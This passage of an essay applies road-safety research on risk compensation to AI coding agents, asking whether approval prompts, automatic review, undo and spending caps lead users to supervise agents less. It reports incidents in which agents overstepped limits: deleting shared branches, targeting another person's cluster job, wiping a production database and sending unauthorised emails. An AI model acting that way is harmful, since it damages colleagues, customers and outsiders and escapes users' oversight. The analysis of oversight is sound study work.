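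A change from 16% to 77% is large enough that a strong response should have been visible. But roadside observers can miss small changes, and a publicity campaign that accompanies a law may make everyone more careful for a while. Experiments have sometimes found a response where roadside studies did not. People who drove a go-kart without a belt and then put one on went faster, and Dutch drivers who did not normally wear belts drove faster on a motorway when researchers made them wear one. A belt law is meant to reach people like these Dutch drivers, so their response may matter more than the average driver's.

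People have also argued over whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) covers 23 studies of the question. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it.

The count makes the case look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compared people who wore helmets with people who did not, and ten of them suggested that helmet wearers rode more safely, but that may be because careful people buy helmets. A careful cyclist who becomes slightly bolder after getting a helmet may still be more careful than someone who has never worn one, and a comparison between the two would not show the change.

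Only three of the studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Esmaeilikia and colleagues rated these highest and judged that none of them supported risk compensation. In one, which Phillips and colleagues ran in Norway, cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while cyclists who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers correctly point out that slowing down after losing protection does not prove that people speed up after gaining it, and the unchanged speed of the new wearers tests this more directly. However, the regular wearers' speed did depend on their protection. They may have sped up gradually over the months after they bought their helmets, which a short trial with new wearers could not detect.

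The two supportive studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured what cyclists do on the road after putting on a helmet. One measured how much room motorists left when they overtook. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye-tracking camera attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks when inflating a balloon on a computer screen. The helmet gave no protection in this task, so they could not have been taking more risk because they were better protected. If the result is right, safety equipment can make people bolder without their thinking about protection, which is a different mechanism from risk compensation.

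Some helmet evidence does suggest risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a more recent study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they did not, though this study also compares different people. Research on face masks is easier to interpret. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stand closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation is "at best partial".

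### Why people respond to some protections and not others

Drivers responded little to seat belts, but the Munich taxi drivers offset much of the benefit of their anti-lock brakes. One explanation for the difference is that brakes help a driver avoid a crash, while belts and airbags only reduce the injuries from it. A driver can feel better brakes every time she uses them and can take advantage of them to drive faster.

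*Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a test of this idea on taxis driving to Oslo airport. Researchers filmed 213 taxis in traffic without the drivers' knowledge, then asked the drivers about their cars and habits when they arrived. Drivers with anti-lock brakes left shorter gaps to the car in front. Speeds did not differ, but the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags.

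This is weaker evidence than the Munich trial because nobody assigned the taxis at random. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also changed lanes less and wore seat belts less often, but the researchers found that other differences between drivers or cars might explain both. Differences that their questionnaire didn't cover could also explain the shorter gaps. Still, the result fits a test-track study that Issues in Science and Technology also describes. Drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes drove slightly faster on wet surfaces and ended up needing the same distance for an emergency stop as drivers with ordinary brakes.

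James Hedlund surveyed the evidence for and against risk compensation in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers, published in 2000. According to the summary of his framework in *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018), people are unlikely to respond to a safety measure if they do not easily notice it, if it does not affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if something tightly controls their behaviour.

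Anti-lock brakes meet all four conditions for risk compensation. Drivers notice them, the brakes change how the car handles, drivers want to arrive sooner, and nobody stops them from following the next car more closely. Most drivers never see an airbag inflate. They notice a seat belt, but it does not help the car turn or stop, so it gives them less reason to drive differently.

The next table applies the same conditions to agents. Its entries are inferences from how the products work, and nobody has tested them on users.

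| Safeguard | Does the user notice it? | Does it affect her? | Does she have a motive to change? | Is she free to change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Yes, whenever it interrupts | It slows her work and asks for a decision | Strong: she wants the work to continue | Yes: she can approve without reading |
| Automatic review | Mainly when she turns it on or it blocks something | It removes interruptions | Strong: she can leave long tasks running | Yes, except for actions that the reviewer blocks |
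| Undo | Yes, once she has used it | It makes mistakes cheaper | Strong if fear of mistakes was holding work back | Yes |
| Spending cap | When she sets it or reaches it | It tells her the most she can lose | Depends on whether she wants to buy more | Only below the cap, unless she can raise it |

If these entries are right, the seat-belt record is less reassuring for agents than it seems. Most of the safeguards resemble anti-lock brakes more than seat belts, because they change how the user works, companies advertise them, and their benefit is often that the user can delegate more work to the agent. Undo is probably the most like anti-lock brakes, since the user can feel the difference the first time she restores a file, much as a driver feels a shorter stop.

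The spending cap looks like the safeguard most likely to keep its benefit, because it limits the loss however much the user trusts it. An employee who cannot raise her employer's cap has very little room to take more risk through larger purchases, although she may still stop checking small ones.

Automatic review is harder to classify. Where it is the default, some users may barely know that a second model is checking the agent's actions, and they can't rely on protection they don't know about. They will still see fewer prompts and so check less, but that drop in checking results from the product's design rather than from their trust in the safeguard.

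Hedlund's conditions help sort safeguards, but they don't predict how large an offset will be. Two safeguards can meet all four conditions while riskier behavior offsets 5% of one's benefit and 70% of the other's. Whether a safeguard meets the conditions can also change over time. A user may ignore undo for months, then recover an afternoon's lost work with it and start trusting it with everything.

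### Driver assistance

Using an AI agent is more like driving with driver assistance than driving an ordinary car, because the user watches something else do the work. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed the driver chose and slows it behind other traffic. Lane centring steers to keep the car in its lane. A car that does both has partial automation, but its driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

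The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has measured both drivers' speed and their attention. In a study published in 2021, 40 drivers from the Boston area each used one of two car models for four weeks. On motorways, they were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit with driver assistance on than without it, and when they did speed, they exceeded the limit by more. The researchers looked only at free-flowing traffic, because drivers mostly use cruise control on clear roads, where they can also drive faster. This removes one source of bias, but drivers in a hurry may still be more likely to switch the system on.

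The extra speed was only about one mile per hour in the zones where it was largest. The IIHS calculated that this would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, before counting any crashes the assistance prevents. Cruise control keeps a longer gap than many people would choose, so the assistance could still improve safety overall.

A 2020 IIHS study tracked the attention of 20 drivers in the same two models. After a month, drivers who used lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. A test in the first week would have missed much of this change. The drivers may have felt safer, or they may have grown bored after watching the car steer correctly for hours. Twenty drivers are too few for a precise estimate.

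These studies measured two behavioural responses to closely related equipment: driving faster, which increases exposure, and looking away, which reduces supervision. The two can occur together, and their effects would then multiply, as they do for agent users. The IIHS studies do not establish that the same driver does both at the same moment.

Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to react to a car ahead, has roughly halved rear-end crashes in IIHS comparisons of cars with and without it. But in 2024 the IIHS reported that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Both systems can act faster than a person, but partial automation takes over the work that kept the driver's attention on the road. A driver with emergency braking still has to drive, and the system does nothing on most trips, so she has little to get used to.

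This doesn't prove that drivers cancelled the whole benefit of partial automation, because nobody knows how many crashes lane centring would prevent if drivers watched the road as closely as before. The contrast does suggest a distinction between agent sessions that users watch and those they don't. A reviewing model that occasionally blocks a destructive command while the user keeps reading the agent's changes works like emergency braking. The same model in a session that nobody is watching is closer to partial automation, and we can infer little from the seat-belt studies about how much of its benefit will survive.

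### The objection that the argument costs lives

Some researchers object to how people use the risk-compensation argument, whatever the size of the offset. Opponents of helmet laws have cited it as a reason to block or repeal them. If the offset is small, blocking or repealing these laws leaves people less protected.

*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can happen. Researchers in Bordeaux had lent bicycles to volunteers, given some of them free helmets, and measured their speed with street cameras. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without helmets averaged 16.8 km/h, a difference the researchers called risk compensation.

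But the Bordeaux researchers had not measured anyone's speed before handing out the helmets. They assigned the helmets at random, but the volunteers decided when to wear them, and helmets appeared in only 5.1% of the observations of men. Radun and colleagues suggest that a man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and put one on for a fast ride at the weekend. In that case, the helmet would not have caused him to ride faster. The Bordeaux researchers themselves thought the effect was too small to cancel the helmets' protection. Even so, 15 of the 20 publications that cited the study used it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admit making the same mistake in an earlier report.

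The debate over HIV prevention has been similar. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people take before possible exposure to HIV, and a recurring worry is that they will then have riskier sex. *Give PrEP a chance* argues for moving on from the concept of risk compensation, partly because Peltzman's results have "proven to be erroneous". That claim goes further than the traffic evidence, since later researchers rejected his finding of a complete offset but several of them found a partial one.

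Britain's seat-belt law shows why it is a mistake to drop the question altogether. Before belts became compulsory in 1983, the geographer John Adams predicted that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Parliament asked for careful studies, and they did not support his prediction. In one of them, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers. They also found that deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists, but left open whether the law had caused these increases. If it had, Parliament would have had a good reason to keep the law and also do more to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

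A partial offset also changes how much harm people should plan for. Suppose a company expects 100 harmful agent actions a year and buys a safeguard that stops 80% of them, so its managers prepare for 20. If staff take more risks in response and offset 25% of the safeguard's benefit, there will be 40. The safeguard still prevents 60 harmful actions a year and may well be worth buying, but the people who clean up afterwards will have twice as much work as the managers planned for.

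## The case that more delegation is the benefit

Peltzman and his critics disagreed about how much of the added safety drivers offset by taking more risks, but they all counted deaths and injuries. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, argued at the time that being able to drive more intensely should also count as a benefit, if only because it saves time. He recalls this in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*. Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its goal, which is a narrower question than whether it left people better off.

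The same argument applies to agents. On this third view, a safeguard that lets people get much more done has worked even if total harm stays the same. The developer who went to lunch may come back to a restructured payments module, which she wouldn't have if she had delegated only small jobs. The offset includes the extra risk she took but not the benefit of the module.

### What the makers promise

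Agent developers openly present safeguards as a way to delegate more. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in September 2025, it told users they could now pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Cline, a coding agent, has a similar feature. According to *Checkpoints*, a page in Cline's documentation, the feature makes auto-approve "practical", because without it the agent could make many changes before the user noticed a problem. The page recommends auto-approving edits and commands, letting the agent finish, and then reviewing the result. For risky changes, it advises users to let the agent proceed and to restore the files if the change fails.

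Anthropic was inviting users to increase their exposure, and Cline also invites them to supervise the agent less as it works. These statements show what the makers want users to do, but not how many users do it or how much harm follows.

Some customers describe the benefit the same way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic's website. One of them, Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to look at in the morning. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said. Anthropic had a strong incentive to pick satisfied customers, but if Zhou is right, that night's work would not have happened without automatic review.

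### Safety as a price cut

Even when an agent is free to run, the price of delegating a task to it includes the harm the user expects and the time she spends checking. A safeguard lowers that price. Henderson treats risk compensation as an application of the law of demand, under which people buy more of something when its price falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task is worth 10 to a user but giving it to an agent carries an expected loss of 12, so she leaves it undone. A safeguard then cuts the expected loss to 4, and she delegates the task for an expected net gain of 6. Expected harm has risen from 0 to 4, so anyone who counted only harm would conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

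Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, applied this reasoning to cars. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them with official accident records. Airbags and anti-lock brakes had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. They stressed that a safety device can still produce social benefits despite offsetting behaviour.

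The inference is less certain than the principle, because nobody measured how fast these drivers drove or how much time they saved. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both a complete offset and no offset. The paper also gives the official engineering forecast for the reduction in injuries as 20% in one place and as much as 40% in another. If the lower figure is right, the best estimate implies that there was no offset, and therefore no faster trips to explain.

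The theory is better supported. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) models people who can make a loss less likely by taking care, which requires effort. When a free improvement, such as a better treatment for a disease, reduces the size of the loss from 10 to 9, people take less care. The table shows two of the paper's numerical cases, with offsets calculated from its figures.

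| | Care protects only oneself | Care mostly protects others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 20% → 30% | 10% → 13% |
| Expected loss | 2.00 → 2.70 | 1.00 → 1.17 |
| Cost of taking care | 5.00 → 4.05 | 0.45 → 0.365 |
| Total cost per person | 7.00 → 6.75 | 1.45 → 1.535 |
| Offset | 450% | 270% |

In the first case the improvement greatly increases losses, but people are better off because the effort they save is worth more to them than the extra losses. In the second case the offset is smaller, but everyone ends up worse off because each person saves only a little effort and suffers from everyone else's carelessness. We therefore can't judge whether a safeguard was worth having by the size of the offset. When nobody's carelessness affects anyone else and people understand their own risk, an improvement in the model always helps.

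Energy economists reached a similar conclusion about the rebound effect, in which people heat or drive more when doing so becomes more efficient. *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications* (Chan and Gillingham, 2015) analyses how this affects welfare. *Welfare Implications of the Rebound Effect From More Energy-Efficient Passenger Cars* (Alfawzan and Gasim, 2017) summarises the result: the extra heating or driving always makes people better off when it doesn't harm others.

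Driving imposes such costs. Alfawzan and Gasim calculated the effect of a 10% improvement in fuel efficiency for 100 countries. In most of them, the pollution, congestion and accidents caused by the extra driving outweighed its value to the drivers. When they set the costs of congestion and accidents to zero, as a rough stand-in for lighting or air conditioning, the extra use was beneficial in most countries. EDF, an American environmental group, considers the rebound "very likely to be welfare-improving", but also says that costs such as air pollution have to be weighed against the benefits.

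### Who bears the loss

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard persuades a user to delegate work she had been holding back. Delegating the work is worth 40 to her. It adds expected harm of 15 to herself and 30 to other people. She gains 25, so she goes ahead, but she and the others together lose 5. If she had to compensate the others for their harm, she would compare 40 with 45 and not delegate the work.

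With these numbers, the extra delegation is worthwhile overall only if it harms others by less than 25, or if others also benefit from it. Peltzman's pedestrians got nothing from the drivers' faster trips, but colleagues who have been waiting for a new feature might value it at 10. That would turn the loss of 5 into a gain of 5.

Agents can harm several kinds of people who didn't choose to rely on them, including colleagues who share code and computers with the user. In one incident Anthropic recorded among its staff, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a project kept on a server that a team may share. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

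Customers' data is also at risk. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an incident that exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people after an engineer used an in-house agent to help with a colleague's technical question. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes a coding agent that wiped the production database of a company called PocketOS during a routine task. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

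Messages reach people who may not know an agent is involved. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a personal assistant that sent emails without its users' consent during private testing.

These accounts show that the 30 in the example stands for something real, but not that a safeguard encouraged anyone to take the risk. The size of that number will vary a great deal with what people share. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2003) estimated that a typical additional driver in California raised other people's insurance costs by $2,231 a year. The increase appeared quite small in states with little traffic. Likewise, an agent working on a private hobby project probably poses little risk to other people.

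Some users already seem to take other people into account. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Both men delegate freely when a mistake would mostly waste their own time, and hold back when it would affect somebody else. But they were dealing with people they work with, who can complain, and we can't assume that users are as careful with strangers.

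The type of safeguard may also matter. In the model in Traynor's *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003), measures that reduce a person's typical loss per accident increase the harm to others, while measures that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. Traynor's earlier paper, *The Effects of Varying Safety Conditions on the External Costs of Driving*, estimated that safer driving conditions reduced the at-fault driver's costs more than other people's.

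If the model applies to agents, which nobody has tested, undo is more dangerous for outsiders than automatic review, because undo can't recall an email that review could have blocked. Hoy and Polborn are less confident that preventing accidents always helps others. Rumble strips wake drivers who drift off the road, but tired drivers may take fewer breaks because of them. Similarly, if automatic review catches most mistakes, users could stop looking for the rest.

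### Users who misjudge the risk

The user in the example gained 25 because she correctly expected 15 of harm to herself. If the true figure were 50, she would lose 10, even without counting anyone else's losses. The argument from the law of demand assumes that users know how much harm to expect.

A user's choice to delegate more to an agent is weak evidence that she is better off, because she can't weigh a risk that she misjudges or doesn't see. Cline tells users that checkpoints reduce the consequences of a mistake to "nearly zero", which could easily widen the coverage gap. People also overlook visible danger. When Anthropic inserted a plainly dangerous command into a coding study, most of the paid testers approved it.

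The other objection is that outsiders never agreed to the risk. A user may reasonably risk her own files, but someone who receives an email her agent sent by mistake has no say in how much she delegates and doesn't share the benefits.

People who hold the third view can accept both objections and still argue that counting only harm leaves out the value of the work done. If harm were the only measure, the best agent would be one that nobody uses. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people don't always buy the safest ladder, because they accept some risk "to derive the benefits of the related activity".

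This answer works well for ladders, because the person who saves money on a ladder is usually the one who falls off it. It works much less well for the stray email, where the loss can fall on someone other than whoever delegated the work. The natural remedy is to make the delegator bear more of that loss. Employers already bear some of it, since damage to shared code costs the company money whichever employee caused it. Who pays for harm to people outside the company depends on contracts, insurance and the law. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, advises companies to use their agent records when they set contractual commitments and insurance assumptions, and warns that many may have no process for notifying outsiders affected by an agent.

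### Three ways to keep score

A fuller version of the invented example shows how much the possible measures can differ. Before the safeguard, the user delegates 100 tasks, which cause 25 units of harm to her and 25 to others. The safeguard prevents 80% of both kinds of harm. She then adds 50 riskier tasks, the extra work described earlier.

| | Before | Safeguard, same work | Safeguard, extra work |
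|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Harm to the user | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Harm to others | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| Total harm | 50 | 10 | 55 |
| Harm per task | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Value of the extra work | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Net benefit compared with before | – | 40 | 35 |

Harm per task fell by about a quarter, so a maker could truthfully advertise that delegating had become safer. But that average combines the old tasks, at 0.10 each, with the new ones, at 0.90. Total harm, which is what matters to whoever has to clean up, rose by 10%, an offset of about 113%. The net benefit is positive, so having the safeguard is still better than not having it, although the benefit would have been slightly larger if she had kept to her old work.

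Net benefit is the right measure for deciding whether to introduce a safeguard, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A company can count the incidents its agents cause, but it has to guess what the extra work was worth. For example, Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode finish more code changes, but some of those changes may be worth little.

Even an accurate net figure doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the last column, the user is 45 better off than before the safeguard existed, and everyone else is 10 worse off. She could pay them for the damage and still be 35 better off, but she can keep the full 45 unless a contract or a court makes her pay.

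## Do approval prompts and automatic review make users watch less?

Users seem to check agents less closely as they get used to them, much as drivers paid less attention after a month with lane centring. Why this happens is harder to establish, but it matters because only some of the possible reasons count as an offset.

### Four explanations

Suppose the developer with the payments module read every approval prompt in January but by June approves them without looking. Any of three things could explain the change: risk compensation, habituation, or justified trust in a better agent.

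A company that looks only at averages could also see checking fall because careful early users left or hurried newcomers arrived, even if no individual user checked less than before.

| Explanation | When checking should fall | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Soon after the user learns of a safeguard, and further if she thinks it is strong | Checking recovers if she learns that the safeguard is weak |
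| Habituation | As she sees more prompts, even if her protection never changes | Checking recovers after a break, or when prompts look different |
| Justified trust | As the agent makes fewer mistakes, with or without a safeguard | The number of mistakes she misses doesn't rise |
| Changing mix of users | When different people join or leave | The fall disappears when researchers follow the same people |

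These explanations call for different remedies. Showing fewer prompts should help a habituated user, but it won't help someone who has stopped reading because she relies on automatic review. If the agent really has become safer, there may be nothing to fix.

### What experienced users do differently

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new users with experienced ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

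Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn on auto-approve, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent partway. The two trends together therefore fit users who have stopped approving actions in advance and now watch the agent work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 57% reported that they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary.

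The same figures also fit a decline in supervision, because experienced users' turns may be longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but interrupts less often per action. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, though typical turns may have changed much less.

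Developers interrupt agents more to correct their work than to prevent harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A user could therefore interrupt often to correct the agent's approach and still miss a command that deletes her data.

Neither trend can show that a safeguard caused the change. Turning on auto-approve removes a safeguard, so risk compensation could explain it only if some other protection made users feel safe enough to go without prompts. Undo is an obvious candidate, but almost everyone in the comparison had it nearly from the start. The auto-approve data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic introduced checkpoints, its undo feature, that same month.

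The comparison also depends on which users reach 750 sessions. A new user needed about five sessions a day, every day, to get there by the time the study came out in February. People who use an agent that heavily probably differed from other users when they signed up, and may have wanted to give it more independence all along. Anthropic raises a similar possibility in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may reflect users adjusting it to suit preferences they already had.

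### A dangerous prompt among harmless ones

A study published in August 2026 measured attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

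Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

That decline suggests habituation. The testers received no new safeguard between the first prompt and the fiftieth, so a growing sense of protection can't easily explain why they caught less. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, or tired by the end.

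Habituation also accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early on, before they had time to get used to the prompts, and 95% later, so the harm getting past them rose by a factor of about 1.14. By the break-even rule, that increase would cancel the benefit of a safeguard that stopped 13% of harm, but would barely reduce the benefit of one that stopped 80%.

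The artificial setting probably made testers less careful, since they had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. This would itself be a form of risk compensation, but it would be present from the first prompt, so it would affect the overall catch rate more than the decline. However, testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. A developer reviewing a command aimed at her own database would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody has run the same test on people's real projects.

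Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%. If the two made unrelated mistakes, testers should have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so we can't simply multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both would miss a command.

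Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If real users are equally inattentive, they lose very little protection when automatic review replaces their prompts. But Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that performed better. Plainly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch than actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

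### Approval rates and permission settings

In ordinary use, people refuse very few prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 study found 97%. It is hard to judge users' attention from these rates alone, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic, so the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny are evidently willing to object to other things. This gives some support to the idea that prompts to approve commands, in particular, reduce users' attention. The support is limited because people can reject a safe plan if they dislike its approach.

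The apparent rise from 93% to 97% fits every explanation in the table. Users may have grown more used to the prompts or come to rely on other protections, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or newcomers may have been less cautious. The two figures may also cover different kinds of prompts.

Many users have gone further and turned off prompts. An allow-rule tells Claude Code to run a certain kind of command without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one for shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission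 checks bypassed.

These users may not have felt safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, found that 80 involved auto-approval. It describes users who accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. People who knowingly give up protection to save effort aren't engaging in risk compensation, just as drivers aren't when they leave their seat belts off because they find them uncomfortable. The sample contains only reported cases, so it can't show how dangerous auto-approval usually is, but it does show why some people choose it.

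A changing mix of users could distort all these averages. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, so many users must be fairly new. Suppose half of an agent's users are veterans who bypass checks in 40% of sessions, half are newcomers who do so in 20%, and everyone runs the same number of sessions. The average is 30%. If the number of newcomers then triples, the average falls to 25% even though nobody has become more careful. An influx of new users can therefore hide a decline in supervision, or create the appearance of one if newcomers bypass checks more often than veterans.

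Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Replacing some of the developers in a sample could therefore easily change its average reported autonomy more than changing the kind of work they do.

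### What users say about their own checking

Usage records do not contain people's reasons, but surveys can collect them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Many said that more than one explanation applied to their own behaviour.

- **Compensation:** 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions.
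- **Habituation:** 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time.
- **Trust:** 31.8% paid less attention after the agent had worked reliably several times.

The first figure is the most direct evidence that agent users respond to protection. One respondent asked for tighter limits on folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time. But we can't conclude from the percentages that compensation is more than twice as common as habituation, because people are more comfortable saying they would grant a permission more readily in an isolated environment, which sounds sensible, than admitting to carelessness. The figures also don't measure how much extra risk anyone took. If isolation removes 90% of the danger and users then grant permissions twice as often, they still keep most of the benefit.

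The survey by Wu and colleagues is a rough check on these answers. If protection makes people bolder, developers with more safeguards should give their agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any of them. This is weak evidence against compensation, because cautious developers may adopt more safeguards and also grant less autonomy, which would hide any boldness the safeguards caused. Comparisons of cyclists with and without helmets have the same weakness.

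Developers in this sample who had reason to worry about agents weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who hand over more work to agents come across more bad practices, including their own. The finding doesn't fit easily with the simple theory that users watch less because they feel safe.

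There is some evidence that users have good reason to check less. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find complaints about agents in 163,487 Reddit posts. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent didn't follow the expected procedure, for example by ignoring instructions or leaving an agreed plan, fell from 31% to 21%. The researchers suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. However, this is a share of complaints, not a failure rate, so it can also fall because people complain more about something else, and complaints about agents that ran on without progress or wasted resources did rise over the period.

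An agent's good reputation can mislead users even when the agent has earned it. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different failures, and they thought the most severe ones were the hardest to notice. A user who has seen fewer and fewer mistakes may be right that the agent has improved at ordinary work. But she has learned much less about whether it ever copies a password to the wrong place, because she probably wouldn't have noticed if it had.

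### An experiment with three kinds of permission

Researchers have to assign safeguards to people in order to separate a safeguard's effect from the traits of the people who choose it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, assigned safeguards to 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

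One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private information.

| Kind of permission | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach that ran |
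|---|---|---|---|
| Every action asked | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People with automatic review saw fewer prompts, so if habituation mattered in so short a session, they should have refused more. They refused slightly less, which is consistent with risk compensation, but a six-point gap could easily be chance in groups of 34 and 44 people. Eighteen prompts may also be too few for habituation to set in.

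The people who wrote their own rules approved far more overreach. Selection explains part of the difference, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private data did not see those prompts, which left the more permissive users to answer them. But it can't explain all of it. Even if we count every action that a rule allowed or blocked automatically as a refusal, the group approved 54% of the overreach, well above 40%.

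Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how participants rated their control, effort or understanding. This counts against the explanation that writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, since they should then have reported feeling more in control. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just chosen "ask" for spending expects to approve some purchases. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. And with no real money or messages at stake, participants had little to lose by saying yes.

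### Medicine bottles and swimming lessons

None of the agent studies shows that a safeguard makes people supervise less. Research on parents comes closer to showing this, and it is relevant because parents also supervise someone who acts independently and doesn't always see danger.

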